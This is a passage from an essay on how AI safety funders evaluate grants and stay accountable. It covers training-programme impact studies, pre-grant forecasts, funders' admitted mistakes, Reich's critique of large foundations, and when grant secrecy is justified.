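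Smaller programmes would have to pool their data. With 60 people in each group, a difference between 80 and 40 per cent would be easy to detect. An evaluator would need about 290 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 80 and 70 per cent. A small study that found no clear effect would therefore not show that a programme had failed.

A commenter who has worked with ML4Good, another training programme, raised a more serious problem. ML4Good runs its courses mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, whom it expects to achieve more than the rest combined. A funder would learn little about them from a study of borderline applicants. Thomas-Walters replied that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Both may be right. A funder can use her comparison to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme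 should exist.

Another commenter suggested choosing fellows by lottery from the best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and want to choose whom they work with, and that every cohort matters if powerful AI is only a few years away. Those are fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to studying past applicants, which wouldn't affect who is chosen for the next cohort.

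### An outside evaluation of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is much cheaper than MATS. Its participants join small research teams for a few weeks. Its organisers hired the research consultancy Arb Research to assess it, and Holton and Yagudin published the results in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. They surveyed alumni and looked up the careers of 101 participants from three of the camps. If someone had done more safety research after the camp, the evaluators judged whether that person would have succeeded without it.

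Arb estimated that 5 to 10 per cent of AI Safety Camp participants plausibly become AI safety researchers because of the camp. In a fundraising appeal, the camp's organisers cited Arb's preliminary estimate that each new researcher costs $12,000 to $30,000. Together, the two ranges imply that the camp spends only about $1,200 to $1,500 on each participant.

That is far less than $125,000, but the comparison is unfair because the camp introduces people to research, and other funders often pay for the training and salaries that follow. Its new researchers may also be less experienced than MATS's. The evaluators had to guess what each person would have done without the camp. They acknowledge in their report that it attracts people already interested in AI safety, some of whom may not have needed it.

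Holton later converted the cost into years of research, adjusted for quality and for how soon the work happens. If a new researcher costs $30,000 and contributes 10 such years, $1 million buys 333 years. He found this similar to the Center for AI Safety's estimate for one of its courses. But the 10 years is an assumption, and if only the next three years matter, the same $1 million buys 100 years, even though the camp's results haven't changed.

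The evaluation was not fully independent. The camp paid for it, the organisers could comment on a draft, and Arb's two directors were former participants, though Holton, who led the work, had no such connection. The published report still included evidence against the camp, which makes it more credible than a figure in a job advertisement.

### Forecasts made before a grant

To make a forecast, a funder has to say in advance what success would look like. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting tools, has estimated the chance of a specific result at different levels of funding for many AI safety organisations. In the forecast for Forethought, success means that two government publications or AI company policies cite its new work as a basis for action by the end of 2028.

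A donor needs to know how much a grant raises the forecast chance of success. If the chance were 10 per cent without a $200,000 grant and 14 per cent with it, the donor would be paying $5 million for each expected additional success. Crediting the grant with the full 14 per cent would make it look more than three times as effective.

Strict definitions stop people from arguing later about whether a grant succeeded, but they can miss most of its value. FutureSearch notes that many AI companies already use tools from Transluce, which studies how AI models behave, but don't say so publicly. If such a tool prevented an accident inside a company, the forecast would still count as a failure. Such definitions also reward groups that seek publicity. The test for ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, is easier to meet fairly. It requires 250 lawmakers to sign ControlAI's statement,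 roughly twice as many as had signed when FutureSearch made the forecast.

After 2028 anyone can check whether Forethought got its citations, but not how it would have done with a different amount of money, because it will have received only one level of funding. A funder could compare forecasts with results across many grants to learn whether its forecasters are too optimistic, as Open Philanthropy did with its staff's predictions. To learn how much difference the money made, the funder would also have to follow similar applicants it turned down.

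Donors can use this method without a forecaster. Before paying, they can write down two or three results they expect, the chance of each with and without the grant, and the date they will check. This takes perhaps an hour and makes it much harder to redefine success afterwards.

### When funders admit mistakes

The most useful public example is Coefficient Giving's admission that it was slow to expand its technical safety grants. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) estimated that it spent roughly $50 million on this work in 2024. Berger attributed the delay mainly to the funder's difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and its disappointment with earlier technical grants.

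Giving to technical safety more than tripled the next year, to $157 million across more than 200 grants, according to Coefficient Giving. That fixed the slow pace of giving, but the total doesn't show whether the new grants are better than the disappointing ones. Berger didn't say which grants had disappointed him, so other funders can't learn from them.

A year earlier, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) had already listed more aggressive hiring for catastrophic risks among its lessons, and staff time was still short in 2026. A review is more useful if the next one reports whether the funder acted on its lessons.

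Giving too little is also an easy mistake to admit, because it implies that the grants themselves were good. On policy, Berger went further and admitted that he hadn't predicted how strongly opponents would organise against AI safety rules. He wondered whether safety advocates had caused some of the backlash by overreaching, and mentioned the original version of a failed California bill. A funder that supports advocacy should examine that kind of harm as closely as its missed opportunities.

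### Reich's case against large foundations

Even an effective grant raises the question of why the donor should be the one to decide. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, argues that large-scale philanthropy turns private wealth into public influence. In an interview reproduced in Pocket's *Against Big Philanthropy*, he called it "unaccountable, non-transparent, donor-directed, perpetual, and tax-subsidized".

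Nobody can remove a foundation's donor, whereas voters can remove a government and a company loses customers if it serves them badly. Grantees rarely criticise the people who pay them. A foundation can also last forever, so a rich person's preferences may guide spending long after their death. In *Just Giving*, Reich objects that the tax system rewards this arrangement even though charity does surprisingly little for people in need.

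The subsidy can be very large for donors who give shares that have risen in value. Suppose an AI company employee gives a charity $1 million of long-held shares that cost almost nothing. At the top US federal rates in 2026, the deduction saves up to $350,000, and the employee avoids up to $238,000 in tax on the gain. Compared with selling the shares and keeping the proceeds, the gift can cost the employee as little as $412,000. The employee alone chooses the charity, although the government may have forgone tax worth more than half the gift.

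Reich would keep foundations because he thinks they can do two things well. They can pay for public goods that most voters don't want, which makes a society more diverse. They can also run long, risky experiments that politicians and companies avoid, because a foundation doesn't face elections or need a profit. If an experiment works, a government can take it up with public approval. On this view, foundations' lack of accountability is acceptable only because of what it lets them try.

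Early AI safety funding fits that defence well. Open Philanthropy began working on the subject in 2015, when few others would. Four years later it gave $250,000 to the project that became MATS, which was still a side project with no permanent full-time staff. Public institutes have since taken up tests and research that Open Philanthropy supported. The complaint about perpetual foundations is also weaker here, because Good Ventures' founders intend to spend their fortune within their lifetimes.

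The defence is weaker for a field where one funder provides more than half the money, because Reich's argument for diversity depends on many donors making different choices. An experiment also helps the public only if other people can see the results. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has reviewed MATS in detail several times but never published the reviews. Governments and other donors therefore can't use what may be the best evidence on the field's best-known training programme.

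Policy grants need a stronger justification than research grants because everyone has to obey a law that results from donor-funded lobbying, while researchers can ignore a mistaken alignment theory that a donor funded. Legislators still have to vote for the law, but the donor has influenced which proposals and experts they hear.

Boston Review's *Money, Power, and Constraint* replies that Reich's idea of accountability is too formal, since even unelected federal judges respond to public opinion. AI safety funders face similar pressure from journalists and politicians, but critics can only object to grants they know about. Critics also want different things. Boston Review's *Watchdogging Foundations* describes critics on the left who want foundations to do more for social justice and critics on the right who want them to do less. Some critics of AI safety donors think the donors exaggerate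 the danger, while others think they protect AI companies. No funder can satisfy both groups, but it can give them reasons they can examine.

### Ways to make funders more accountable

A public list of grants lets outsiders find conflicts of interest and neglected work, but it can mislead them if it is incomplete. Berger warned in 2025 that his organisation's database gave an "increasingly inaccurate picture" because it generally left out grants by donors other than Good Ventures. He was considering dropping the database. Manifund's Trace can fill in some missing grants, but not the reasons for them. If a short explanation took a day of a grantmaker's time, at about $1,000, it would add 0.01 per cent to the cost of a $10 million grant. Some evidence suggests that public scrutiny works. Thomas-Walters's audit led ML4Good to publish its own impact assessment, which only a funder had previously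 seen.

Kidd doubts that outsiders would evaluate AI safety work better than Coefficient Giving, which employs most of the field's top grantmakers. His concern is reasonable for judging a research agenda, but it applies much less to checking how many rejected applicants found jobs, which requires skill in evaluation. He agrees that an independent review by a capable team would be better than one by a funder. A funder could avoid the problem at AI Safety Camp by paying for the review, letting someone else choose the reviewer, and promising in advance to publish the result.

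**Involving the people affected.** Advanced AI could harm almost anyone, so no single group can speak for everyone affected. A funder could instead consult a random sample of the public. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn let 50 randomly selected residents decide how to give away €25 million of her inheritance. Over six weekends, they chose 77 organisations. This shows that ordinary people can agree on grants within a few months, but not that their grants did more good than hers would have. Such a panel could help an AI safety funder set priorities for policy work, for example by judging how much economic benefit to give up for a lower risk. It would be less useful for choosing between two technical proposals.

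**Paying critics.** In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. A prize can bring in arguments the funder hasn't considered, but the funder still decides which criticism deserves money. A critic whose salary depends on the funder has a reason to be gentle. Several years of general support, paid through another organisation, would protect critics better. Funders sometimes support critics this way, as the OpenAI Foundation did with its grant to PICO California.

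### When to keep a grant private

Some secrecy protects people. Naming a researcher in an authoritarian country could put them in danger, and publishing details of security work could show attackers where a system is weak. Unofficial talks between rival countries may fail if the participants have to defend every meeting in public. Grantmakers may write less honestly about an applicant's weaknesses if they expect the applicant's competitors to read the assessment.

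These reasons rarely justify hiding a whole grant forever. A funder can publish the amount and purpose but leave out a name, or wait to publish until the danger has passed. It can keep its frank assessment private and still publish a summary of why it made the grant. If even the grant's existence must stay secret, an outside auditor could read the file, and the funder could publish the number and total value of such grants that year.

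Lawmakers and voters need to know who paid for the advice they receive, especially when the donor has a financial interest in the law. Neither embarrassment nor the risk that opponents will criticise a policy group's donors justifies secrecy.
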